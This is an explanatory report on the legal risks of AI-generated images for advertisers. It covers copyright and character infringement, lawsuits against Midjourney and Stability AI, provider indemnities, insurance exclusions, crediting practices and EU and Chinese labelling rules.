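Imitating a style is lawful because copyright treats style as an idea, which it doesn't protect. In *Unpacking the US Copyright Office's Third Report on Generative AI*, Groothaert asked DALL·E 3 for a sea view in the style of Van Gogh and got swirling skies and bold brushstrokes that closely resemble *The Starry Night*. Van Gogh's copyrights expired long ago, but the same rule applies to the style of a living painter.

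The freedom to imitate a style does not include copying an artist's particular choices. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), Columbia had commissioned a poster that imitated Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan. Columbia was free to draw a city in a whimsical, sketchy style, but the judge ruled for Steinberg because the poster also reproduced the cover's layout, angle and details of individual buildings. The judge added that style is one ingredient of expression, so a shared style can strengthen a case that rests on other similarities.

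A character can have copyright protection separate from any single drawing of it. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, the Ninth Circuit held that the character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive. Mario easily meets this test. As a result, according to *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025), a picture of Mario dancing still infringes even if Nintendo never drew him dancing.

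The illustrator's claim over her fox is harder to decide. For it to succeed, the fox would need a distinctive feature, such as a crooked tail, that recurs throughout the book. The claim fails if the poster's fox shares only the scarf.

### How a generic prompt can return a famous character

An image generator can produce a character the user didn't name. *AMCR* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for a plumber with a red hat and blue suspenders, which may return Mario. If most training images with captions mentioning such a plumber show Mario, removing noise to match those words produces Mario.

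*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) points out that models can reproduce a character's defining features in new poses and scenes without reproducing any one training image. Conversely, it notes that a model may memorise something that copyright hardly protects, such as the plain mannequin on which online shops display T-shirts.

This distinction helps reconcile findings that seem to conflict. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) checked output from two models for copied training images, using a threshold at which chance alone would flag about 1% of the images, roughly 25 per model. Both models had far fewer flagged images than that, and the researchers judged those few to be coincidences of style. This is good evidence that the models don't routinely copy individual pictures, but they could still often copy characters.

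Researchers at Sony AI measured the second kind directly. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 widely used models in March 2026 on 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. A third of the 1,809 prompts named the subject. The rest described it without the name, in up to 60 words or a list of keywords. For each prompt the service either refused or produced an image, and a second AI model judged whether the image contained the subject. The main measure was

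occurrence rate = images with the recognisable subject ÷ all prompts tried

so refusals lowered a model's score.

All 14 models readily produced recognisable characters, people or logos. The 11 commercial models refused some requests, but at very different rates. On average, they refused requests for logos least often and drew logos most successfully.

These results show that the risk exists on every major tool, but they don't show how often an ordinary designer would run into it. A language model wrote the descriptions that leave out the character's name after being told whom to describe, so they are much closer to the character than a casual request for a friendly fox. The recognisability test is also looser than the legal test of substantial similarity, as Hoag and colleagues acknowledge. Sony owns many characters, which gives it an interest in the subject, but the method is open enough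 for others to check.

Image generators have better filters than they did in their first years. *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, an early test by Tom's Hardware, found that most of the generators it covered drew Mickey Mouse, Bugs Bunny and Darth Vader on request. Google's tools now block many Disney characters, including Yoda and Elsa, according to TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters*. Google made the change after Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025.

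These filters mainly protect owners who can write such letters. An illustrator with one moderately successful picture book probably isn't on anyone's blocklist, and the designer is less likely to recognise her fox than to recognise Yoda. A little-known work can therefore be riskier for an advertiser, because nobody approving the poster will notice the copying.

A designer can easily search the web for similar pictures before publication and keep artists' names and titles out of prompts. Adding instructions for the model also helps. In the experiment on prompting, researchers got the Pixar car Lightning McQueen from a model called PixArt, then got a different car by adding task instructions. They found that lowering the risk can make the picture fit the request less well. Cheng (2026), in *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?*, describes a tool from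 a start-up, CopySight, that scores AI-made media for copyright risk. A low score could help show that a company took care, but a judge would still compare the two pictures.

### The user as defendant: Hachette's book covers

The artist Robert Santora designed covers for ten books by the thriller writer Sandra Brown. He sued the publisher Hachette after it reissued her books with new covers. Weld (2025), in *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*, described the suit on 20 June 2025 as being about AI, as did most other coverage.

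The complaint was much less definite. It mentioned AI once, as one of the techniques Hachette might have used to derive the new covers from his art, according to Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026). Hachette replied that its staff designers had made the covers. Plagiarism Today believes Hachette, which has in-house designers and restricts its authors' use of AI.

By early July 2026, a federal judge in New York had dismissed Santora's claims because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, so whether Hachette used AI did not affect the outcome. Law360 reported the ruling in *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, and the "For Now" suggests the dispute may continue.

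The result fits ordinary copyright rules. Santora relied partly on a large sans-serif font and a streamlined look that Brown's earlier covers lacked. In *Romancing the AI*, the law firm Farella Braun + Martel had predicted that he would have difficulty because copyright doesn't cover general design trends. The firm added that a particular combination of layout, composition, colour and lettering can be protected, even if no single element would be.

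A publisher that did feed a freelancer's old covers into a model would be in a worse position than Hachette. The upload is itself a copy, which the freelancer's contract may not allow, and it proves that the publisher had access to the covers. The freelancer would still need to show that the new cover copied protected expression. A company that commissions art should therefore check whether the contract permits AI reworking before anyone uploads a file.

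### The provider as defendant: Midjourney and Stability AI

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025, the first copyright suit by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, gives "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" as a sample prompt from the complaint. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit that September, and the court joined the cases.

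The studios argue that Midjourney directly infringes by copying, displaying and distributing their characters. They also argue that it is secondarily liable, meaning responsible for infringement by its users.

Midjourney answered that its service creates pictures from scratch in response to prompts, using patterns it learned the way any artist does. It also said that it can't police tens of millions of users and relies on owners to report problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. But Sterne Kessler's *The (Media) Empire Strikes Back* argues that Midjourney's content moderation has hurt its defence, because a service that can block gory or sexual images will find it hard to argue that it can't block Darth Vader.

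In March 2026 the Supreme Court gave Midjourney a new argument. Record companies had won a verdict against Cox, a broadband provider whose customers shared pirated music. Cox appealed, arguing that copyright law did not make it liable for its customers' infringement (Techdirt, *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision*, 2026). The Court agreed. A service provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, which means it either encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to provide the service while knowing about the infringement is not enough.

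In July, Midjourney asked the judge to throw out the contributory infringement claim on this basis. The request was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The studios reply that *Cox* leaves room for claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. They have also sued MiniMax, which advertised its video tool as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket", the kind of evidence of intent that such a claim needs.

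*Cox* may help Midjourney defend against that claim, but it doesn't affect the claim of direct infringement. The comparison is also weak because Cox only carried files that its customers had chosen, while Midjourney's model generates the picture. American courts generally hold someone liable for direct infringement only if they did something to cause the particular copy. The studios will argue that Midjourney caused it by training and running the model, and Midjourney will argue that the user caused it by typing the prompt.

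That argument matters to users because Midjourney's best defence would make them the infringers. If the defence succeeds, a designer who types a prompt and gets an image of Chewbacca would be the only one who made the copy.

The case may also produce unusually good evidence of access. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data, including captions, behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and behind its video model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. A single illustrator could hardly afford to obtain or search such a collection.

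*Andersen v. Stability AI* began earlier, in January 2023, when a group of artists sued on behalf of others like them. They accuse Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway of copyright infringement. According to the law firm Finnegan, Judge William Orrick ruled in 2023 that the artists could not challenge the generated images without showing that they were substantially similar to the artists' own. The surviving copyright claims are mostly about training and what the models contain, not particular generated images. At a hearing on 29 September 2027, Orrick will consider whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether to decide claims without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has postponed the hearing twice and doesn't expect to do so again, but he has set no trial date.

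Courts outside the United States have ruled on some of these questions. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its main claims, which concerned training and outputs. It attributed this to weak evidence that infringement happened in Britain and a lack of knowledgeable witnesses from Stability AI, according to Copyright Alliance's *ICYMI*. Getty still claimed that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability had imported. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this claim because the model's weights don't store Getty's photographs. The judge later let Getty appeal on that point.

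Getty had a small success on trade marks. Some older versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with distorted copies of the Getty Images or iStock watermark. The judge found trade mark infringement in a few of these cases, said it was very limited and in the past, and rejected the argument that users were responsible for the watermarks. One week later, a Munich court took a much stricter view of copyright in a case about song lyrics. It held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of lyrics they could reproduce, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible when simple prompts produced the lyrics.

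DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content infringe pre-existing copyright works?* (2026) notes that the debate about AI models has mostly concerned training. Chinese courts, however, ruled early on outputs, in disputes over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable because its image service, which ran on another company's model, generated images of Ultraman on request. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and ordered the site to block such prompts. It also criticised the site for having no complaints channel, not warning users and not labelling the images.

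A second case, in Hangzhou, concerned a platform where users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models, which they then shared. The platform had not made the pictures, but the court held that it should have noticed the infringement of such a famous character and acted, and awarded 30,000 yuan. Both sums are far smaller than the American figures. The more important result for providers is a duty to take reasonable precautions, which a business that builds an image tool on someone else's model can't pass to the supplier.

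### Trade marks, faces and disputed training data

A generated picture can infringe a trade mark without infringing copyright. A drink advertisement might show a runner whose shoes carry three stripes, and the shoemaker could argue that buyers will think it sponsors the drink. As with copyright, it doesn't have to prove that the use was intentional. The high success rate for logos in the Sony AI test makes this a realistic risk. Fake signatures are another risk. *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) reports that ChatGPT put real cartoonists' names on fake *New Yorker* cartoons, including Brendan Loper's "BLOPER" on one of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among clouds. A company that published that cartoon would seem to claim that Loper had drawn it, and could face a claim of false endorsement and have to apologise. Someone should check the corners of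 every picture for signatures before it goes to print.

A recognisable person can object even if the image doesn't copy an existing photograph. American states protect people against commercial use of their identity under the right of publicity, which some courts interpret broadly. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the Ninth Circuit let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. Chinese law gives people rights in their portrait and name, and applies the portrait rules to voices, according to a WIPO presentation on an AI imitation of the singer Sun Yanzi. Britain has no general image right, so a celebrity must show that buyers would think they had endorsed the product. Several places also require consent or a notice for computer-made performers. The safest prompt describes age, mood and clothes without mentioning anyone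 famous.

Ordinary customers are rarely liable for how a model was trained, because the provider did the copying, but disputes over training can still affect them. A court could restrict a model that many campaigns depend on, and a business that downloads a model and runs it itself might be handling an infringing copy if Getty wins its appeal in Britain. American rulings have differed so far. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, rejected a fair use defence for a legal research tool trained on Westlaw, and an appeal was still undecided in mid-2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Meta's defence on the evidence before him. Anthropic will pay about $3,000 per book in a $1.5 billion settlement, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), although that dispute concerned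 pirated copies. Photographers are still suing. Evox, which photographs cars, accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

### Who pays: indemnities

Since 2023 the large providers have offered indemnities to business customers, usually promising to defend the claim and pay any damages or settlement. The table shows the main features of their standard offers. Providers revise these terms often and large customers negotiate their own, so a customer's cover depends on its signed contract.

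| Provider | Who gets it | What it covers | Main conditions and exclusions | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Businesses whose contract includes it, for eligible Firefly output | Copyright, trade mark, publicity and privacy claims | Not other companies' models inside Adobe's apps, nor problems caused by the customer's changes or context | Set in the contract |
| Microsoft | Paying business customers of Copilot and its Azure OpenAI service | Copyright claims over output | Customer must keep filters on and follow required safeguards; no trade mark claims over use in trade | Standard terms exempt it from the general cap |
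| Google | Customers of listed Cloud and Workspace services | Claims over training data and over output | Not if the customer meant to infringe or bypassed filters; no trade mark claims over use in trade | Set in the contract |
| OpenAI | Business and API customers | Intellectual property claims over output | Not if the customer should have known, ignored safety features or modified the output; no trade mark claims over use in trade | Set in the contract |
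| Getty Images | Customers who license images from its generator | Claims over the licensed image | Ordinary stock-licence limits on changes and uses | None advertised; iStock, its cheaper brand, offered up to $10,000 per image |

Adobe and Getty can offer broad cover partly because they trained their models mainly on licensed stock pictures. Getty's generator also blocks images of brands and famous people. For a campaign picture with no special requirements, such a tool is a reasonable choice even if another model makes better pictures.

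OpenAI's exclusion for modified output conflicts with the advice on copyright, because the edits that can give a designer some copyright may also make her lose the indemnity. The agency can ask for narrower wording that excludes only claims caused by the changes. It should also save the unedited output, which would show that the disputed fox was there before anyone changed the image.

Under the exclusion for customers who should have known, the provider would also have a good reason to refuse to pay if the prompt included "in the style of" and the illustrator's name, or if the customer kept printing the poster after she complained.

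The indemnity also protects only the provider's customer, which is normally the agency. The drinks company has to rely on the agency's promise in their contract, which is worth no more than the agency can pay. A careful client asks which tool the agency will use, whether its account comes with an indemnity, and whether that indemnity covers clients. Free and personal accounts usually don't have one. Even a good indemnity may not cover the cost of pulping posters and buying a new campaign.

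Midjourney offers users no comparable protection and provides its service without warranties. Under its long-standing terms, if a user knowingly infringes someone's rights and this costs Midjourney money, the company will try to recover that money from the user. An agency that uses Midjourney for client work therefore carries the risk itself, unless it has insurance.

### What insurers now leave out

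Many American businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which has traditionally covered copyright claims over the policyholder's own advertisements. Such a policy is now less certain to cover the drinks company's fox poster. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes claims involving generative AI from the whole liability cover, and another removes them only from the part that includes advertising. An insurer can add either at renewal. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies, which applies to any use of AI.

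An insurance exclusion for AI-generated content matters even when a person made most of the image. Depending on the exclusion's wording, an insurer might refuse a claim over a hand-drawn poster with one AI-generated cloud. The company would then have to argue about whether the claim arose from the cloud.

Agencies and publishers can buy media liability insurance, which covers claims over what they publish and may include AI output if the insurer agrees in writing. The insurer will ask which tools staff use and who checks the images, and a wrong answer could void the cover.

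Trade mark claims are the most likely to be left uncovered. Three of the five indemnities exclude them for pictures used in trade, and general liability policies usually exclude them too. Logos are also what the models in the Sony AI test reproduced most readily. An advertiser can reduce this risk by having someone who knows the market's brands check each picture at full size before approving it.

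## Who should be credited for an AI-generated image?

The law rarely requires a company to credit anyone for an AI-generated image. A credit line could name the person who wrote the prompts and edited the result, the model that generated the image, or the artists whose work was used to train the model. In many countries, the person who wrote the prompts has a legal right to be credited, but only if they count as the author. No country gives that right to a model. Artists whose work was used in training generally don't have it either, unless the image copies their protected work.

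### The right to be named

Moral rights, which include the right to be named, normally stay with authors even after they sell their copyright. Most countries recognise these rights because those countries belong to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. Someone who isn't the author can't use them to claim credit, so the man in Munich could not have insisted on his name beside his three logos.

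Li, who won the Beijing case over the portrait at dusk, had the right to be credited, and the court treated the missing watermark as a breach of it. The judges added that Li had to tell the public clearly that AI had made the picture, and they found the tag "AI illustration" sufficient.

British law treats copyright ownership and credit separately. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 may make someone the statutory author of a computer-generated image, but the Act excludes computer-generated works from the right to be named as author. The copyright owner could sue someone who copied the image but would have no right to a credit.

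American law gives artists no general right to be credited. A 1990 statute gives that right to the makers of original artworks and of signed, numbered editions of up to 200 copies, but it excludes advertising, packaging and works made for hire. An illustrator who draws a fox by hand for a lemonade poster therefore needs a clause in her contract to have a right to credit.

Crediting the wrong person can also cause trouble. Suppose the agency credits the picture-book illustrator whose work was probably used to train the model. She did not draw the poster, and she may not want people to think she did. British law lets people object to false attribution, and in the United States she might claim false endorsement. An agency should ask artists whose work was used in training before crediting them by name.

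### False notices and missing names

A copyright notice is also a kind of credit, because it names an owner. Notices are optional in the United States, but using a false one with fraudulent intent is a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Copyright Notices* says the offense covers putting a false notice on an article, distributing such an article, and importing one for distribution. The maximum fine is $2,500, and private parties cannot sue.

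A company that puts "© 2026" on a poster, honestly believing it owns the copyright in the fox image, has not committed this offence. The better reason to word the notice precisely is that a rival's lawyer could quote an exaggerated one in court. The notice "Text and border © 2026" covers only the parts a person made.

Section 1202 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects copyright management information, such as the author's name, the title and the licence terms attached to a work. It forbids anyone to remove this information intentionally if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help infringement. Artists can sue over violations, and a court can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each one without proof of loss. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes section 1202 as a challenge to AI models that is less well known than the debate over fair use.

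The challenge is now weaker where it concerns models' output. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), programmers complained that two coding assistants reproduced their code without attribution. On 16 September the court held that the assistants do not "remove or alter" attribution information, because they create new works that never contained it. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as a limit on a narrow provision. By the same reasoning, an image model that draws the illustrator's fox without her signature has not removed her signature. The artists suing Stability AI had already lost a similar claim because the generated pictures weren't identical to theirs, and LexBlog reported that they could seek to revive it if the programmers won.

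Claims about training are still possible. The Ninth Circuit declined to consider whether developers break the law by removing names from works before training on them, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. In December 2025 a New York judge let a claim of intentional removal proceed in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, according to Barry Sookman (2025). Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed such a claim about artworks but let the artist try again.

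An advertiser is more likely to break section 1202 by removing copyright management information from an actual copy of a work, as when a designer crops the signature off a scanned drawing before uploading it to an image tool.

### Author, director or client

The U.S. Copyright Office's comparison of prompters to clients also matters for credit, because clients aren't usually credited for the art they commission. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* notes that few people think of the Sistine Chapel ceiling as a collaboration, although its patron dictated some of the content.

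*Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) rejects the comparison between an AI user and a client commissioning an artist. It argues that AI users who dislike part of a picture change that part themselves, whereas a client can only send the artist back to work. That is true of inpainting and hand editing, but rewriting a prompt is much like sending the artist back to work. Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, finds the human contribution in the concept and the final editing, and thinks repeated prompting can add up to authorship.

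Copyright law must decide whether someone is an author, but a credit line need not. A film's credits can name a director, a writer and an editor without calling any of them the sole maker. *Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same thinking to AI. An architect deserves credit for a building without laying a brick, and a carpenter deserves credit for workmanship but not for the design. By this test, someone who chose and revised a generated picture may deserve credit as an editor or director but has no grounds to claim sole creation. For the lemonade fox, "art direction by" the designer would be accurate, but "illustration by" would not, unless she had redrawn a good deal of it.

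### Two prizes that tested disclosure

When Jason Allen entered *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in the digital art contest at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, he told the organisers that the work was by "Jason Allen via Midjourney", according to IFLScience. The New York Times' *AI Generated Art Won a Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* (2022) reported that the fair's rules allowed any artistic practice that used digital technology, and that its spokeswoman said his disclosure was adequate. But the two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program.

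Both judges later said they would have given him first prize anyway. One of them, Dagny McKinley, told Hyperallergic that the story in the picture had drawn her to it. These statements are weak evidence, because the judges made them after the award, while defending it against angry artists. The case is better evidence about how to word a credit line. Readers who haven't heard of a product learn nothing from its name, and "generated with Midjourney, an AI image tool" would have avoided the confusion.

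In 2023, the fair required entrants to disclose any use of an AI generator. Allen called this a "discriminatory mark", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023). AI users still entered, accounting for 19 of the 55 digital entries that year, and one of them won third prize in the professional division.

In December 2022, the German photographer Boris Eldagsen entered "The Electrician", an AI-generated picture of two women in the style of an old photograph, in the Sony World Photography Awards to test the contest. The rules allowed "any device", and he did not say how he had made the picture. According to his own chronology in *Sony World Photography Awards 2023* (Eldagsen, 2023), the organisers told him on 2 March that he had won his category. He explained his use of AI the next day, and on 7 March they replied that he could keep the award.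 On 13 April he went on stage in London and refused it, saying that AI images and photographs should not compete with each other.

Eldagsen and the organisers disagree about who misled whom. Australian Photography's *Artist refuses prize for AI creation at Sony World Photo Awards* reports that the organisers said they had known AI was involved and that the creative category welcomed experiments. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Photographer refuses top award* (2023) reports that they also told the BBC he had misled them about how much AI he had used. Eldagsen's quoted emails support his claim that he told them before the ceremony, but not his later account to Falmouth University that he explained the method as soon as he heard of his selection in mid-February. By his own dates, the jury chose the picture without knowing how he had made it.

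Eldagsen wanted separate competitions for photographs and AI-generated images. Some photography contests have separated the two, while others have banned AI-generated images. World Press Photo, a news photography competition, proposed in 2023 to admit them to one experimental category, then excluded them after photographers protested. Separate categories also rely on entrants being honest about how they made their images. In 2024 Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo that appeared headless in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, and it won a prize before the organisers disqualified it.

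### How credits are worded now

Stock libraries mostly disclose that an image is AI-generated but don't name the model. Adobe Stock, which began accepting AI-generated images in 2022, required contributors to declare them and labelled them as AI-generated for buyers. Getty Images stopped accepting them from contributors the same year.

A stock library's notice that an image is AI-generated may not reach the printed page. In 2023 readers noticed an apparently AI-generated wolf on the British paperback of Sarah J. Maas's novel *House of Earth and Blood*. The book credited Adobe Stock. This credit correctly identified the supplier but didn't tell readers whether AI had made the image. The publisher, Bloomsbury, said it hadn't known the image was AI-generated when it licensed it.

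Amazon's self-publishing service asks authors to declare AI-generated covers and illustrations, but only to Amazon. The Modern Language Association, whose citation style many American universities use, recommends citing the prompt, tool, version, company and date, without treating the tool as the author. Art dealers prefer to credit the human artist. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) found that Christie's listed the lots in its 2025 sale of AI art under the artist's name and year of birth, not under a model or platform.

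For a commercial picture, a credit line such as "Art direction: [designer]. Fox generated with [tool], an AI image model; border painted by [artist]" names the people involved and shows how the picture was made. It also helps the company comply with the provider's terms if they forbid passing off output as human-made. The line is too long for most posters but fits on a campaign web page.

### Whom people credit and blame

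In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with an early image generator, for $432,500. Christie's had publicized it as a work created by an artificial intelligence. The Paris collective Obvious kept all the money, and Robbie Barrat, the artist whose code it had apparently reused, got nothing.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether the way an AI is described affects who gets credit. Participants read a story about the making of an AI artwork that either sold at auction or led to a copyright fine. One version described the AI as an artist's tool, and the other described it as an artist. Readers of the second version gave less responsibility to the human artist and more to the AI and the technologist who had built the algorithm, and they divided the money the same way. In both versions the artist came first, followed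 by the curator who selected the work, the technologist, and the "crowd" whose pictures had trained the system.

The training artists did much better in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024). Its 432 American participants made pictures with DALL·E 3, judged other people's, or did both. They rated how far they agreed that each party was an author, with zero as the neutral point:

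- the artists whose work trained the model: 0.58
- the user: 0.51
- the AI model: 0.03
- the company that developed the model: −0.48

Public debate since 2020 may have improved the standing of artists whose work trains the models, but the two studies asked different questions. The later study also told participants at the start that such models learn from human work, which probably raised the artists' score. Its creators rated their own authorship 0.85 points lower than other participants who had also used the tool rated it. The researchers had expected creators to claim more authorship than others gave them.

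A person who edits an AI-generated image more visibly can probably expect more credit. In *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, Kamper, Lin and Holyoak (2025) asked 235 people in one experiment and 119 in another about art derived from human or AI sources. According to the DGK Law and Cognition Lab, how much a person had changed the source mattered more than whether a human or an AI had made it.

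In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), Sahni, Dierk and colleagues studied 20 people editing real images with an AI assistant. (Riya Sahni, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is not the Indian applicant Ankit Sahni.) Participants credited themselves for directing the changes and the AI for the visual details, which is close to the line the Copyright Office draws. Fourteen rated their own share lower when the AI had suggested what to edit. Seeing a log of their actions reminded participants of steps they had forgotten, but often didn't change their minds about who deserved credit. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason not to calculate credit from the number of clicks or prompts.

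Blame works differently from credit. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. When the post was useful, participants gave Robin 12 to 25 points less credit on a 100-point scale if a standard chatbot had written it. When the post was harmful disinformation, using the chatbot did not reduce the blame, and British participants blamed Robin about 11 points more for using it. The experiment concerned text, so it is only indirect evidence about images. Avery and Schuster's *AI Artists on the Stand* is closer to the case of the lemonade poster. Participants read about a company that had used either a human designer or an AI system for its artwork, and the study found a systematic bias against AI-generated works in copyright disputes. An advertiser that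 says AI made its image may receive less credit for it and is unlikely to be blamed much less if it causes harm.

### Tracing a picture to the artists behind it

Crediting training artists individually would require knowing whose pictures influenced a given output. Researchers call this data attribution. The ideal test is to train the model twice:

influence of a picture = error on the output without that picture in training − error with it

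The error measures how badly the model removes noise from the generated fox. If training the model without one of the illustrator's drawings makes the error much larger, that drawing helped produce the fox. Repeating the training of a large model for each of two billion pictures would take too much computation, so researchers use shortcuts.

Of the methods for tracing which training pictures influenced an output, a similarity search takes the least computing. It finds the training pictures that look most like the output. It is quite good at catching near copies, but looking alike doesn't prove influence. Another method makes the finished model forget the generated image, then checks which training pictures the model now handles worse. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Adobe tested this on a model small enough to retrain. They removed the pictures the method had picked out, retrained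 the model from scratch, and checked how much worse it was at producing the same output. The method did better than earlier ones on this test.

That is good evidence for small models, but it doesn't show that anyone can fairly divide a fee among the millions of pictures behind an ordinary output. A generic image of a fox draws a little on thousands of fox pictures, and leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing. Copies cause a similar problem. If the illustrator's drawing appears on 300 websites, removing one copy has no visible effect, so a naive calculation would give her nothing. Attribution is more useful for warning that an output is close to a particular picture than for dividing fees.

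Most existing payment schemes pay for training instead of for each output, which avoids having to work out whose pictures influenced an output. Since 2023, Adobe has paid bonuses to stock contributors whose pictures trained Firefly, based on how many pictures they had supplied and how often customers licensed them. Shutterstock set up a contributor fund with a share of its income from licensing pictures for AI training. Getty Images shares revenue from its generator with contributors, based on how many of their files are in the training set and their past licensing income. Bria, an Israeli company that trains on licensed pictures, says that it pays owners according to their influence on each output, so the fairness of its payments depends on how well it measures that influence.

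All four schemes pay people who supplied pictures to a participating library or company. They don't cover the picture-book illustrator whose fox a developer copied from the open web. For now, to be paid, she would have to negotiate a licence herself or sue.

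## Which laws require AI-generated images to be labelled?

The European Union and China have the broadest labelling laws. In the EU, nearly every AI-generated image must carry a hidden mark that software can read, but only deep fakes need a visible label. China requires both on most AI-generated images published online. South Korea, India, California and New York have narrower rules, and Britain has no general law requiring advertisers to label AI images. In all these places, a misleading advertisement is unlawful even if it is labelled.

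### The two duties in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the labelling duties between the provider, which supplies an image tool under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the tool professionally.

The provider of an AI image tool must make sure that software can detect the tool's images as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow metadata, an invisible watermark, another technique or a combination, as long as the result is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems. The provider must also offer a detector that gives people an answer they can understand.

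The deployer must tell people that a deep fake is artificial no later than when they first see it. The deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers would need a tool to find it. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough either.

Both duties can apply to companies outside the EU. A New York agency that generates an image of a film star for an advertisement shown in Europe is a deployer under the Act. A company is not a deployer if its image reaches Europe through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

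A client that commissions an advertisement but does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. In the lemonade example, the drinks company left the choice of tools to its agency, so the agency must decide whether the poster needs a label. Some newer agency contracts require the client's written consent before any use of AI. This gives the client some control over the decision, so a regulator might treat both companies as deployers.

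A social network that only hosts the poster is not a deployer, although the European Commission encourages it to preserve the marks. Private individuals who share pictures for fun are also exempt. But a person who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

### Is an ordinary product picture a deep fake?

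The AI Act's definition of "deep fake" is much wider than the usual sense of a video that puts a politician's face on somebody else's body. It covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. "Objects" includes consumer goods, so the definition matters to a large part of the advertising industry, which, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes, has used AI product images for some time.

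The European Commission reads "existing" broadly in the definition of a deep fake. A picture qualifies if its subject could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of a woman who never lived can be a deep fake. Pictures of subjects that defy nature and could mislead nobody fall outside the definition. The Commission's examples include elephants driving cars and a cheese advertisement in which mice argue about the best cheese. The lemonade fox, which wears a scarf and drinks from a bottle, probably needs no visible label for the same reason. A photorealistic fox sniffing a bottle on a real beach would be a harder case, because a real fox could do that.

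Whether a picture would falsely appear authentic depends on its context and likely audience, not on the advertiser's intentions. It may be enough that children or elderly people in the expected audience would be fooled, even if an average adult would not.

According to the Commission, a picture of a real car against an AI-generated background is not a deep fake, provided the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car. The Commission does count a generated picture of a product as a deep fake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for instance by making it look better than it does in real life.

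Applied to a lemonade bottle, this gives three results:

- If the company photographs the bottle and generates the beach behind it, the picture normally needs no label.
- If a model generates the bottle and gives the lemonade a richer colour than the real drink has, the picture is a deep fake.
- If a model generates a bottle that matches the real one exactly, the answer is uncertain.

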